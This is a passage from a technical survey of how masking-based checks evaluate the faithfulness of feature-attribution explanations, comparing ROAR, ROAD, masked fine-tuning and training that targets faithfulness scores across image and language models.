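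ROAD is the best evidence here against the claim that masking checks on ordinary models are hopeless, because it suggests that much of the trouble comes from a crude filler. However, agreement between ROAR and ROAD doesn't prove that either is right, since they may share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found one. Blurring attribution maps before testing them improved the ROAR grade in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD grade in 78 of 81, even though blurring uses only the map and so can't add information about the model.

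Both tests seem to favour masks that come in solid blocks. Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random from a dataset of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 70.99% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.15% when they removed a single rectangle. Neither mask depended on the model, but scattered gaps hide much less because neighbouring pixels resemble one another. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared did so well under ROAR, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects.

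The blurring result may not count against ROAR. Blurring can remove noise from a map, and a less noisy ranking may be more accurate even though it contains no new information. That explanation does not apply to the rectangles, which show that a mask's shape alone can change a ROAR score by more than 40 points.

### How the filler changes which method wins

ROAD's success depends on its filler, and so do the results of the deletion metric. When Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) used this metric to test more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 in *Back to the Baseline*, the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the filler. Someone who wanted a particular method to win could therefore pick a filler that favoured it.

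The effect occurs even in a linear model. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ has an output of 9 at the point (6, 1). Occlusion with a filler of 0 ranks x₁ first, because removing x₁ lowers the output by 6, while removing x₂ lowers it by 3. The plain gradient ranks x₂ first, because its weight is larger. The table gives the deletion score of each order, where lower is better.

| Replacement rule | x₁ removed first (occlusion's order) | x₂ removed first (the gradient's order) |
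|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Lower the feature by 1 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Occlusion wins under one rule and the gradient under the other. Picard and colleagues prove that for any linear model with a zero filler, occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients all reach the best possible deletion score. They also state that plain gradients are best when the rule adds random noise to a feature. (The noise they specify is never negative, which would actually reverse the best order. Either way, that order depends only on the weights and no longer on the feature's values.)

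They then measured 11 replacement rules on two properties that a good filler should have. It should remove information, which they measured by how far the model's raw class scores fell. It should also keep the image similar to the training images, which they measured by the distance to the nearest one in the model's internal representation. Among the existing rules, those that removed information well also produced images less similar to the training images. For most fillers, the model confidently predicted some class even when the image was entirely filler.

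Insertion ranked the methods much more consistently than deletion across fillers, but Picard and colleagues found that this consistency comes from a flaw in the test. Insertion starts from an image that is all filler, and about 80% of the score comes from images far from the training data. The methods that make the image familiar to the model soonest score best, and these are much the same methods under every filler. Most of the deletion score comes from more familiar images, so deletion could be reliable if the filler removed information properly.

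Picard and colleagues describe a case where filling the removed region with realistic content from a generative model fails badly, through a form of the same weakness that affects conditional removal. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. An accurate explanation highlights the snow, so the test removes it, but the generative model uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow. The classifier's output doesn't change, so the accurate explanation gets a poor grade.

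Picard and colleagues propose making a separate filler for each model. They optimise an image until the activations in the model's second-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible, then use it to fill the masked areas. This filler struck a better balance than the others they tested. But because it depends on the model, retraining also changes the test, which makes scores from before and after training harder to compare.

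### Similar models with very different scores

Comparing scores between models is risky even with the same filler. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) compared BERT and RoBERTa, two closely related language models, on four text classification tasks. They replaced words with an "unknown word" token, starting with those that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, until the model changed its prediction. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average percentage of words they had to mask.

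On a dataset of Wikipedia comments, some of them toxic, BERT and RoBERTa were about equally good at the task, with F1 scores (a standard measure of accuracy) of 90.3 and 90.7. Their fidelity scores were 30.4 and 11.8. Earlier work had taken lower scores like this as a sign that RoBERTa is less interpretable, but Crothers and colleagues found a simpler explanation. RoBERTa never changed its prediction for 86% of the comments, however many words they masked, compared with 9% for BERT.

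RoBERTa's behaviour may well be more sensible, since about 91% of the comments weren't toxic and removing words from a polite comment rarely makes it toxic. The metric still gives the lowest possible score to every comment whose prediction never changes, no matter how good the explanation is. Crothers and colleagues suggest calling the property it measures "sensitivity to iterative masking" instead of faithfulness.

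Confidence can also fall and then rise as more words are masked. One classifier rated the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" 99.1% positive. Masking the three most important words lowered this to 71.7%, but masking two more raised it to 94.8%, even though only "words" was still visible.

Training can change these scores a great deal even when it isn't meant to. Crothers and colleagues trained the same types of model on adversarial examples, which are texts with small edits designed to fool a classifier, and then measured fidelity on ordinary texts. On a dataset of online comments, BERT's score rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the method used to make the edits. On film reviews, its score barely moved from 49.1. It is hard to conclude from these scores that the explanations for online comments became up to eight times as faithful.

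AOPC is the average fall in a model's output as the top-ranked features are removed. Its highest and lowest possible values vary from model to model, so *Normalized AOPC* (2024) rescales each score to the range possible for its model. This makes scores from different models easier to compare but takes a lot of computation. The limits of the range also come from masked inputs, so rescaling doesn't separate a model's reaction to the missing content from its reaction to the mask.

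Researchers still make comparisons of this kind. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) compares a standard transformer with a redesigned one by setting the top-ranked features to zero. Performance fell further in the redesigned model, which the paper interprets as stronger faithfulness. As a control, the paper also reports masking random features, which did less harm in both models than masking the top-ranked ones. That supports the rankings within each model, but the difference between the models could arise because the redesigned one is more sensitive to zeros.

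### The fall as a fact about one model

A defender of masking checks can accept all of this and still point out that a drop in a fixed model's output shows how that model responds to the edit. If a classifier's confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.35 when a mask token replaces "wonderful", the replacement caused the drop, however unusual the edited review is. Crothers and colleagues accept part of this argument. They object to comparing models by masking scores, but consider the scores meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model.

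An experiment that Hooker and colleagues use to argue for retraining also gives this reply some support. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, it held steady until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the check without retraining was misleading.

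But the formula for the data suggests that the original model did rely on those 12 features. All 16 features contain the same random noise, and a linear model fitted to them will generally use the 12 to cancel out noise in the other four. Removing the 12 brings the noise back, so accuracy falls. A new model can learn to cancel the noise using only the four, so ROAR was correct that the data can be modeled without the 12. The check without retraining was also correct, because it measured how much the original model relied on them.

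The reply doesn't explain why the output fell. The drop from 0.90 to 0.35 would look the same whether the model no longer had the meaning of "wonderful" or treated mask tokens as a sign of a negative review, which is an example of missingness bias. Knowing the effect of one edit also doesn't show what the model does with the unedited review, which is what an auditor usually wants to know. The filler can also vary while the model stays the same, and all of Picard and colleagues' results come from varying it this way.

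Masking checks still have some value before special training, and that training could reduce it. ROAD's rankings barely changed with retraining, and LIME exposed the classifier's reliance on the word "Posting". Special training could also make the checks more reliable, if their main problem is that ordinary models have never seen a mask. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness so that a masking test is valid only for a model that saw masked inputs during training.

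## The view that training on random masks makes the checks more reliable

Hase and colleagues (2021) argue that occlusion scores don't mean what people take them to mean, and they propose to fix this by training on randomly masked inputs. They accept that a drop in a fixed model's output is a fact about that model. They reject the common complaint that nobody can tell whether the drop comes from lost information or unfamiliar input, because a model familiar with the masked input would be a different model.

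### The argument from what people expect

The argument borrows a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, who call an explanation "socially misaligned" when it conveys a different kind of information from the kind people expect. For example, people may take a highlighted phrase as the basis of a decision when the model actually picked it out afterwards. Hase and colleagues apply the idea to importance scores in four steps:

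1. People expect an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to treat a feature as evidence for or against a decision.
2. They therefore don't expect the score to depend on the random seed, or on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies it has before it sees the data.
3. Ordinary training includes no masked inputs, so the model can't learn its output on them from the data. The seed and the prior largely determine it.
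4. Occlusion scores and masking metrics all use that output, so they convey something people don't expect.

The third step is the best supported, as the earlier example of a BERT model that rates single words illustrates. The second step is too broad, because seeds also affect what a model learns from whole inputs. If one training run produces a model that relies on "wonderful" and another produces one that relies on "utterly", their importance scores ought to differ, because an auditor wants to know about the particular model being audited. The argument applies only to seed effects that enter the scores through the masked inputs.

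### Counterfactual Training

Counterfactual Training adds a masked copy of every text to the training batch, with the same label. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. To see whether this made masks more familiar, Hase and colleagues removed random words from test texts in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. BERT models with the extra training were up to 22.9 points more accurate on these texts than ordinary ones. The choice of replacement rule also made almost no difference after the extra training, though it had mattered a lot for ordinary models. On film reviews, zeroing the word vectors lowered ordinary BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using mask tokens did. The extra training reduced accuracy on whole texts by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets.

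They then scored explanations of both kinds of model. The table shows two of the methods, with scores out of 100. Random search draws random sets of words and keeps the one that scores best, while Integrated Gradients doesn't search for a good score.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness of random search, ordinary model | The same, after Counterfactual Training | Sufficiency of Integrated Gradients, ordinary model | The same, after Counterfactual Training |
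|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.36 | 84.63 | 43.76 | 32.91 |
| BoolQ | 55.78 | 31.62 | 20.78 | 9.05 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.81 | 26.48 | 1.22 | −2.98 |
| FEVER | 32.47 | 18.84 | 9.72 | 4.99 |
| MultiRC | 35.29 | 22.19 | 13.19 | 4.66 |

Comprehensiveness under random search fell on all five datasets, by as much as 24.16 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Hase and colleagues think the earlier scores were inflated, although a lower score would normally indicate worse explanations. An ordinary model's output on a masked text can be almost anything, so a search through enough word sets will find one whose masking sends the confidence close to zero.

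Training on masks brings the model's output on masked text closer to what the visible words support, so the search has less to exploit. Hase and colleagues conclude that it would be a mistake to prefer ordinary models because they seem easier to explain.

The sufficiency results give this reading some support. Lower sufficiency scores are better, and those for Integrated Gradients fell on every dataset. If the training had simply made the models harder to explain, these scores should have got worse too.

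But comprehensiveness may also have fallen because the model came to rely less on any particular word. A model that often sees texts with most of the words missing has to use whatever is left, and it may keep doing so when the whole text is visible. The lower score would then be accurate for the new model, but it wouldn't show that the old model's score was inflated. Li and colleagues' finding that dropout spreads importance more evenly fits this explanation. Both explanations may be true, and an accuracy loss of only 0.7 points doesn't rule out a change in which words the model uses.

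It is also unclear how much the training reduces the influence of the seed, which was the original complaint. Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the training removes this influence. Their 95% intervals, which cover variation between seeds and between test examples, narrow for random search on all five datasets. But the scores also shrink, and on BoolQ and FEVER the intervals widen relative to the scores.

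Training also leaves out most of the masking levels used in testing. Hase and colleagues measure comprehensiveness with 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% of the words visible, and of these only the 50% level occurs in training.

### Masked fine-tuning and a test for familiar inputs

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, close this gap by masking a randomly chosen share of each text, from 0% to 100%. They do this to half of every batch and leave the other half unmasked so that the model keeps its normal performance. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets, with five seeds each. Accuracy on unmasked texts did not fall overall, although the larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic datasets.

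Fully masked text provides a simple test because only its length remains. On such text, the model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. RoBERTa did worse than this baseline after ordinary fine-tuning and roughly matched it after masked fine-tuning.

Random masks still differ from the masks an explanation produces, which might remove every adjective or a whole phrase. Madsen and colleagues therefore test each explanation's masks with MaSF, a statistical test for out-of-distribution inputs. They first record the model's internal values on validation texts with random masks. For a new masked text, MaSF measures how unusual each internal value is relative to the recorded ones, then combines the results into a single p-value, correcting for the number of comparisons. A text with a p-value below 0.05 counts as out of distribution. Only the models with masked fine-tuning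 passed consistently.

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that no such test can prove an input is in distribution. MaSF also doesn't check whether the model's answers are sensible, so a pass means only that the model's internal state looks normal for a masked text.

They then graded nine importance measures. They masked the top-ranked words (10% of the text, for example), recomputed the ranking on the masked text, masked the next batch, and continued until all the text was masked. The score is the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking. A score of 100 means that the first step already brought performance down to the fully masked level. Comparing with random masking has an advantage over plain comprehensiveness because both curves use the same number of mask tokens, so any general reaction to mask tokens largely cancels out.

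The table shows some of the scores for RoBERTa-base. An unsigned measure ranks words by the size of their effect, while a signed one also separates words that support the prediction from words that oppose it. Signed measures can score above 100 because removing only the supporting words can push the model towards the wrong answer. Leave-one-out is plain occlusion applied to one word at a time. Recursive ROAR is an earlier test that retrains the model after each removal.

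| Dataset | Integrated Gradients, unsigned, under Recursive ROAR | Integrated Gradients, unsigned, after masked fine-tuning | Integrated Gradients, signed, after masked fine-tuning | Leave-one-out, signed, after masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 32.9 | 45.3 | 105.6 | 171.3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 35.1 | 35.4 | 77.3 | 130.7 |
| SNLI | 56.7 | 62.3 | 113.5 | 186.6 |
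| Anemia (hospital records) | 12.5 | 52.1 | 161.8 | 165.2 |
| bAbI-2 (synthetic stories) | 42.0 | 98.3 | 136.3 | 136.0 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful. For gradient methods, their evidence is a comparison with Recursive ROAR. The plain gradient's score rose from 26.1 to 40.4 on SST-2, for example, and from 57.8 to 96.3 on bAbI-2. They call this comparison imperfect because the two procedures evaluate different models and Recursive ROAR leaks information about the label. For occlusion methods, they did not measure faithfulness without masked fine-tuning because they consider the measurement invalid on an ordinary model. That is consistent, but it means they support the claim about occlusion with an argument rather than a before-and-after comparison.

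Leave-one-out usually scored well above the gradient methods. Madsen and colleagues expected this, since occlusion uses the model's new ability to handle masks. But leave-one-out chooses words by masking them, and the metric is then computed by masking those words again. Another method in the comparison, a beam search, directly optimises the metric, so its score of 187.3 on SST-2 mainly shows that the search worked.

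The hospital records and the synthetic stories are more informative. On these two datasets, removing the words chosen by signed Integrated Gradients did about as much damage as removing those chosen by leave-one-out. Signed Integrated Gradients never uses the mask token, so this similarity is harder to attribute to a shared dependence on masks. On BoolQ, leave-one-out scored 323.1 and signed Integrated Gradients 118.3. Leave-one-out may be better at finding the words RoBERTa uses to answer those questions, or it may just be better at predicting what RoBERTa does with masks.

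### Missingness bias in images

An image classifier can misclassify an unfamiliar mask as an object. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) describe this effect, which they call missingness bias, in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out random patches in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image blacked out, most of its predictions were unrelated to the picture.

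Filling removed patches with a solid colour made LIME explanations of the ResNet nearly useless. Jain and colleagues generated explanations with eight different filler colours, and the top-ranked patches overlapped little more than random patches would. They then removed the top patches according to four explanations: the ResNet's own, one from a second ResNet trained with a different seed, one from a vision transformer, and a random one. Removing the patches changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate in all four cases.

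They next retrained the ResNet with half of the patches blacked out at random. Its own explanation then did best, ahead of the one from the ResNet with a different seed. This is some of the strongest evidence for random-mask training, and it also bears on the worry that such training makes scores describe the data and not the model. If both networks had reached the theoretical optimum for masked inputs, their scores would have been the same and neither explanation could have done better than the other. The networks evidently still differed, though the difference could still be in how they handle masks, because LIME and the removal test both rely on blacked-out patches.

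The vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave patches out instead of painting over them. Its own explanation clearly beat the others even before retraining, and retraining barely changed the results. Models that can skip part of an input may therefore get much of the benefit without any masked training.

### Calibrating a frozen model

A method from March 2026 tries to remove missingness bias without retraining. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model's weights alone and add a small correction at the end. If z is the list of raw class scores that the model produces, the corrected scores are

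R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a matrix and b a list of offsets. They fit W and b so that the corrected output on a masked input matches the class that the original model predicts for the whole input. They recommend a separate correction for each masking rate. In tests on medical images, exam questions and patient records, this often reduced the bias more than retraining did, although retraining won on a set of brain scans.

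The original network stays unchanged, but LIME or SHAP now queries the network plus the correction, so the explanations no longer describe the original network. Sridhar and colleagues write that their method "fundamentally alters" the classifier, and they intend people to deploy the corrected version. The correction can also change the output on whole inputs, although accuracy on these stayed about the same. Someone who wants to audit the original network could apply the correction to masked inputs only. The occlusion score would then compare an output of the original network with an output of the corrected one.

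Sridhar and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans had better sufficiency after the correction. This is weak evidence that the explanations improved, because the correction is designed to make outputs on masked inputs match the prediction on the whole input. It should therefore improve the sufficiency of almost any selection of features, including a random one.

Sridhar and colleagues' measure of missingness bias is also open to question. They compare how often the model predicts each class on masked and whole inputs, and count any difference as bias. But a model that handles masks perfectly can also show a difference. In BoolQ, the more common answer is correct 62% of the time, so when everything is hidden, the best guess is always that answer. Madsen and colleagues look for this behaviour in a fully masked text. Under Sridhar and colleagues' measure, the same behaviour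 has a bias of ln(1/0.62) ≈ 0.48, compared with zero for a model whose class frequencies don't change.

### Fine-tuning on masks for evaluation

Hase et al. and Madsen et al. recommend deploying the model that was trained on masked inputs. This requires planning for the checks before training ends, so it doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model. The alternative is to fine-tune a copy of the model on masked inputs and run the checks on the copy.

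Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune the copy on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of the input. During evaluation they remove only a random portion of the top-ranked features and never exceed that share, so the test masks stay similar in size to the training masks. They can use one fine-tuned copy to evaluate any number of explanations. Unlike ROAR's training masks, theirs don't depend on the explanation, so the masks' shape can't leak information.

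They also have an unusually direct way to test a metric. They take a reasonable explanation and replace more and more of it with random noise, which gives a series of explanations whose correct order is known. The table shows how well four metrics recovered this order for a ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, when removing the most important pixels first. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 is a completely reversed one. (Zheng and colleagues print these values with the opposite sign.)

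| Metric | Noisy versions of SmoothGrad-Squared | Noisy versions of Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Removal without fine-tuning (Fidelity) | 0.68 | −0.81 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 |
| Partial random removal without fine-tuning (R-Fidelity) | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Partial random removal with fine-tuning (F-Fidelity) | 1.00 | 0.60 |

For Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, the ordinary check and ROAR both ranked the noisier explanations higher. Only F-Fidelity ranked them in roughly the right order. The difference between the last two rows is the effect of fine-tuning, which is large for Grad-CAM and zero for SmoothGrad-Squared. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of images, partial removal without fine-tuning already ranked the explanations perfectly for both methods. On film reviews, even the ordinary check did. So random masks helped in the hardest case, and in several others removing less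 of the input at a time was enough. These tests are also easier than choosing between two good explanations, because they compare a good explanation with noisy copies of itself.

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) match the training masks to the test exactly. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune the model with one random patch blanked in half of the training images. The test then blanks one patch at a time and checks whether the class score drops most when the patches with the highest attribution are blanked.

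Hesse and colleagues are also more careful than most to check what the fine-tuning did to the model. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose slightly on whole images, from 76.12% to 76.92%, and rose from 41.94% to 53.97% when the most damaging patch in each image was blanked. The probability given to the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and the fine-tuned network, compared with 0.133 between the original and VGG-16, which has a different architecture. They take this as a strong sign that the fine-tuned network still uses much the same features. A second ResNet-50 trained with another seed would be a fairer comparison, since two networks of different design are bound to differ more.

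When they ranked 23 attribution methods, the filler hardly mattered. The ranking with a plain filler correlated at 0.99 with the ranking for random colours and at 0.96 with the ranking for blur. Picard and colleagues, who used an ordinary ResNet-50 and removed much more of each image, found that the filler changed the ranking greatly. Some of the improvement may come from removing only one patch. The rankings on the fine-tuned and original networks correlated at 0.89, so the ordinary check was already fairly good when so little of the image was removed.

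The restriction to single patches has a cost, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge: their test doesn't measure the effect of combinations.

### Generative language models

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers that predate current AI models. Work from 2025 and 2026 applies masking checks to generative language models, but little of it tests whether random-mask training makes the checks more reliable on these models.

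The most ambitious attempt is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It is a diffusion model, which learns to write by predicting the masked words in texts, with a masking rate between 0% and 100% for each text. Its developers at Guide Labs argue that a mask therefore has a learned meaning, "no information at this position", which makes masked inputs in-distribution by construction. Unlike the models of Hase and colleagues, which learn to predict the correct label, Steerling-8B learns which words are likely in a gap. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so masking throughout training needn't ruin a language model. Training on masks makes the checks more plausible, but it doesn't establish which words the model uses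 when none are missing.

Sridhar and colleagues made a more direct comparison by including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in their tests. They fine-tuned it on medical exam questions with each word masked half the time. The remaining missingness bias was 0.170 on one set of questions and 0.152 on another. The same kind of training left a bias of between 0.0007 and 0.027 on their image datasets and about 0.006 on patient records. Random masks may work less well for a large language model, but it is hard to be sure because the measure tends to count sensible guesses as bias.

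Other researchers try to avoid the need for masked training. *Noiser* (2025) adds a limited amount of noise to the input instead of removing words, and involves no fine-tuning. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tests unmodified Llama and Mistral models with "soft" masking, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan point out that in earlier versions of this test, a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, and so can look more faithful than it is. They rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same number of words on average. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the models still haven't learned how to interpret a zeroed word.

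### Two features that always agree

Even if random-mask training works as intended, it can hide a feature that the model uses. Suppose a lender's model reads application forms that include a postcode and a town. In the training data the two always agree, and the model approves everyone from one district, where half of the applicants live. The model uses only the postcode when the form is complete, and uses the town when the postcode is missing.

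Random-mask training encourages this fallback, because the town still determines the correct label. The table compares this model with a second one that uses the town first and falls back on the postcode. Each number is the probability of approval for an applicant from the favoured district.

| Form | Model that uses the postcode | Model that uses the town |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 |
| Postcode masked | 1 | 1 |
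| Town masked | 1 | 1 |
| Both masked | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode changed to another district | 0 | 1 |
| Town changed to another district | 1 | 0 |

In both models, the postcode and the town each have an occlusion score of 0, but in the first model, changing the postcode alone turns an approval into a rejection. If that model had been trained without masks, the unfamiliar gap left by removing the postcode might have changed its output, and the check would have flagged the postcode, though partly by luck. Masked training removed this effect, so the check gives no warning about the postcode.

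One reply is to mask features together. Hiding both entries lowers the output by 0.5, so a search over sets of features, like the one Hase and colleagues use, can find that the pair matters. This improves on single-feature scores, though it takes a lot of compute because a 200-word text has 19,900 pairs. But it doesn't show which entry the model uses.

Shapley values divide the credit equally, giving each entry ¼, as in Janzing and colleagues' example of two equal features. Zheng and colleagues note that all features in a group get the same Shapley value if the output depends only on how many of them are visible. The postcode no longer scores zero, but the town gets as much credit as the postcode, although the first model ignores the town whenever the form is complete.

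Madsen and colleagues recompute the ranking after each round of masking because entries can be redundant. Once one of two redundant entries is masked, the other's score rises from 0 to 0.5. In the first round, however, both score 0 and rank below any entry with even a slight effect. If the postcode is masked first, the town then gets all the credit, which is the reverse of the correct attribution for the first model.

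No combination of masks can solve this, because the two models give identical outputs in the first four rows of the table, which cover every possible way of masking the two entries. Any method that uses only those outputs, including LIME, SHAP, RISE and all four metrics, must therefore give the same result for both models. The models differ only when the postcode and the town disagree, and masking never produces such a form.

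Huang and Chan propose making masking more informative by looking inside the model. In a language model, attention weights determine how much each word contributes. The model normally recalculates them when a word is removed, but one version of the test keeps the weights from the original input. If the lender's model switches to the town by shifting its attention, freezing the weights would block the switch, and masking the postcode would lower the output after all. This could distinguish the two models. However, the combination of old attention weights and a missing postcode never occurred in training, so parts of the network still receive unfamiliar inputs.

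A supporter of random masks can reply that the masking check's result of zero is correct if the lender wants to know whether dropping the postcode from the form would change approvals. That result would still mislead someone who wants to know whether an applicant could get a loan by giving a false postcode.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests explanations by removing the sentences they name and checking whether the model's new text still supports the original statement. Removal had a limited effect for every explanation method, because generative models can produce plausible text from what they memorised in training. If a model copies a birth date from a biography in its input but has also memorised the date, deleting the sentence that contains it may not change the output. Changing the date in that sentence would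 show whether the model was copying it.

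## The view that training for faithfulness scores improves explanations

Score-targeted training puts the explanation into the loss, whereas random-mask training teaches a model to handle inputs with missing parts, regardless of the explanation method used later. Supporters of score-targeted training argue that faithfulness depends on both the model and the explanation method, so changing either can improve it. For example, LIME approximates a model near one input with a linear formula, which fits poorly if the model is far from linear there. If training makes the model easier to describe, a better score reflects a real change in the model.

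Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and each is 0 or 1. The models x₁ · x₂ and ½x₁ + ½x₂ then agree on every real input. At the point (1, 1), with hidden features set to 0, each feature has a Shapley value of ½ in both models. Hiding either feature lowers the output by ½ in the sum, which matches its Shapley value, but by 1 in the product. Replacing the product with the sum would therefore make the same explanation correct without reducing accuracy.

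### ExpO and the fit of a linear explanation

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, built a method called ExpO around this idea. They add a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = average of (g(x′) − f(x′))²

The inputs x′ are copies of x with a little random noise added to the features, and g is the linear formula that best fits the model's outputs on those copies. ExpO does not hide any features. On the paper's regression datasets and a set of hospital records, the penalty reduced the error of LIME's explanations by roughly 25% or more, often by over half, while accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. For one example from a housing dataset, the error fell from 1.15 to 0.02.

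They also ran a user study in which participants had to raise a model's predicted house price to a target range by changing one feature at a time, seeing a new explanation after every change. Participants needed 8.00 changes on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with an ordinary one. Of the 54 participants in the analysis, 28 found the ExpO model's explanations more useful and 11 preferred the ordinary model's. Plumb and colleagues conclude that their metrics remain good proxies for usefulness even after training has optimised them.

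This is good evidence for the view, because the participants used the explanations for a practical task that involved no masks. The number of changes also depends on how strongly each model responds to a change, so it doesn't measure the explanations alone. But most participants who preferred ExpO said that its explanations matched how the price then changed.

Training for faithfulness scores doesn't improve every property of an explanation. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) trained models with ExpO's penalties and tested how few features have to change to reverse a decision. The explanations were not sparse, although Plumb and colleagues had found simpler explanations in their own examples. This limits their claim but doesn't contradict it, because an explanation can be accurate without being sparse.

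### How ID-ExpO trains on insertion and deletion

Yoshikawa and Iwata took up the idea in 2024 with a method they call ID-ExpO, which replaces ExpO's penalty with the insertion and deletion metrics. They start from a trained classifier and fine-tune it by repeating four steps:

1. Run an explanation method such as LIME or Grad-CAM on the current model, which gives every pixel a score φ for the correct label.
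2. For a series of cut-offs s, make one image that keeps the top s pixels and another that hides them.
3. Run the model on these images and compute the insertion and deletion terms.
4. Adjust the model's weights to lower the total loss.

The obstacle is in the second step. A pixel is either in the top s or not, so a tiny change in its score usually has no effect on the mask, and gradient-based training gets no signal about which way to move the score. ID-ExpO therefore uses a soft mask, which shows each pixel in proportion to

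r = σ(T · (φ − t))

σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and t lies halfway between the s-th highest score and the next one down. T controls the sharpness and equals one divided by the average gap between neighbouring scores. The insertion image is r · x + (1 − r) · b, where b is a filler such as the average colour of the training images. The deletion image is (1 − r) · x + r · b.

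If three regions score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and only the top one is kept, then t is 0.65 and T is about 3.3. The soft mask shows 62%, 38% and 18% of the regions, respectively, where a hard mask would show 100%, 0% and 0%. With the soft mask, raising the second region's score makes slightly more of it visible, and training can detect whether that helps. With many regions, only those near the cut-off are noticeably blended.

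The full loss is

loss = −log f(x) + λ₁ · insertion term + λ₂ · deletion term + λ₃ · ‖φ‖²

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and the last keeps the attribution scores from growing without limit. The insertion and deletion terms are the same as before, except that they use soft masks. The −log f(x) inside the deletion term repeats the classification loss, but since λ₂ is at most 0.1, this adds at most 10% to that loss's weight.

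The remaining part of the deletion term is a logarithm, so it rewards proportional falls. Cutting the output on a masked image from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the term as much as cutting it from 0.8 to 0.4. Yoshikawa and Iwata also tried −log(1 − f(x∖Tₛ)), which can't fall below zero. With that version, the smaller cut lowers the term about a hundredth as much as the larger one. They chose the version with no lower bound because it gave the best balance of accuracy and scores.

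The gradient also has to pass through the explanation method. For LIME, they hide random sets of superpixels in M copies of the image and calculate

φ = (ZᵀKZ + εI)⁻¹ ZᵀK f̃

where Z records which superpixels are visible in each copy, K holds the copies' weights, f̃ lists the model's outputs on them, and εI is a small stabilising term. Once the masks are drawn, everything except f̃ is fixed. Each attribution score is therefore a weighted sum of the model's outputs, and training changes the scores by changing those outputs. With 200 copies per image and 128 images per batch, a single update requires 25,600 runs of the model for the explanations alone.

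Grad-CAM, which needs no masked copies, takes the feature maps from one convolutional layer, weights each map by the average gradient of the class output with respect to it, adds them up and sets negative values in the sum to zero. Because the explanation already contains a gradient, training on it requires differentiating a second time.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and STL-10

Yoshikawa and Iwata fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, which also has ten classes but larger photographs. They divided each image into 64 squares for LIME. They computed the metrics over the top 30% or 50% of pixels in both training and testing, and compared ID-ExpO with ordinary fine-tuning and two versions of ExpO. They had to adapt ExpO to images by replacing its noise with masks, so its poor results are weak evidence about the original method.

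The table shows what happened to 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images with Grad-CAM.

| Fine-tuning | Both scores improved | Both scores worsened | Mixed or no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID-ExpO | 57.8% | 6.9% | 35.3% |
| ExpO, stability version | 41.9% | 6.7% | 51.4% |
| ExpO, fidelity version | 38.7% | 7.7% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary | 34.6% | 11.1% | 54.3% |

The regularisers improve the scores they were designed to improve, although about a third of images improved on both scores without them. ID-ExpO also had the best average scores for LIME on both datasets and for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, but not for Grad-CAM on STL-10. Training on the top 50% of pixels caused little or no loss of accuracy, while training on the top 30% lowered it. On six tabular datasets, ID-ExpO again had the best scores, but accuracy was sometimes lower when the explanations came from Kernel SHAP.

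It is less clear that better scores mean more accurate explanations. In the two-feature example, the product has an insertion score of 0.5 and a deletion score of 0, and the sum has scores of 0.75 and 0.25. Insertion minus deletion is 0.5 for both, so the two metrics together do not reflect the change that made the explanation correct, although ExpO's penalty would detect it.

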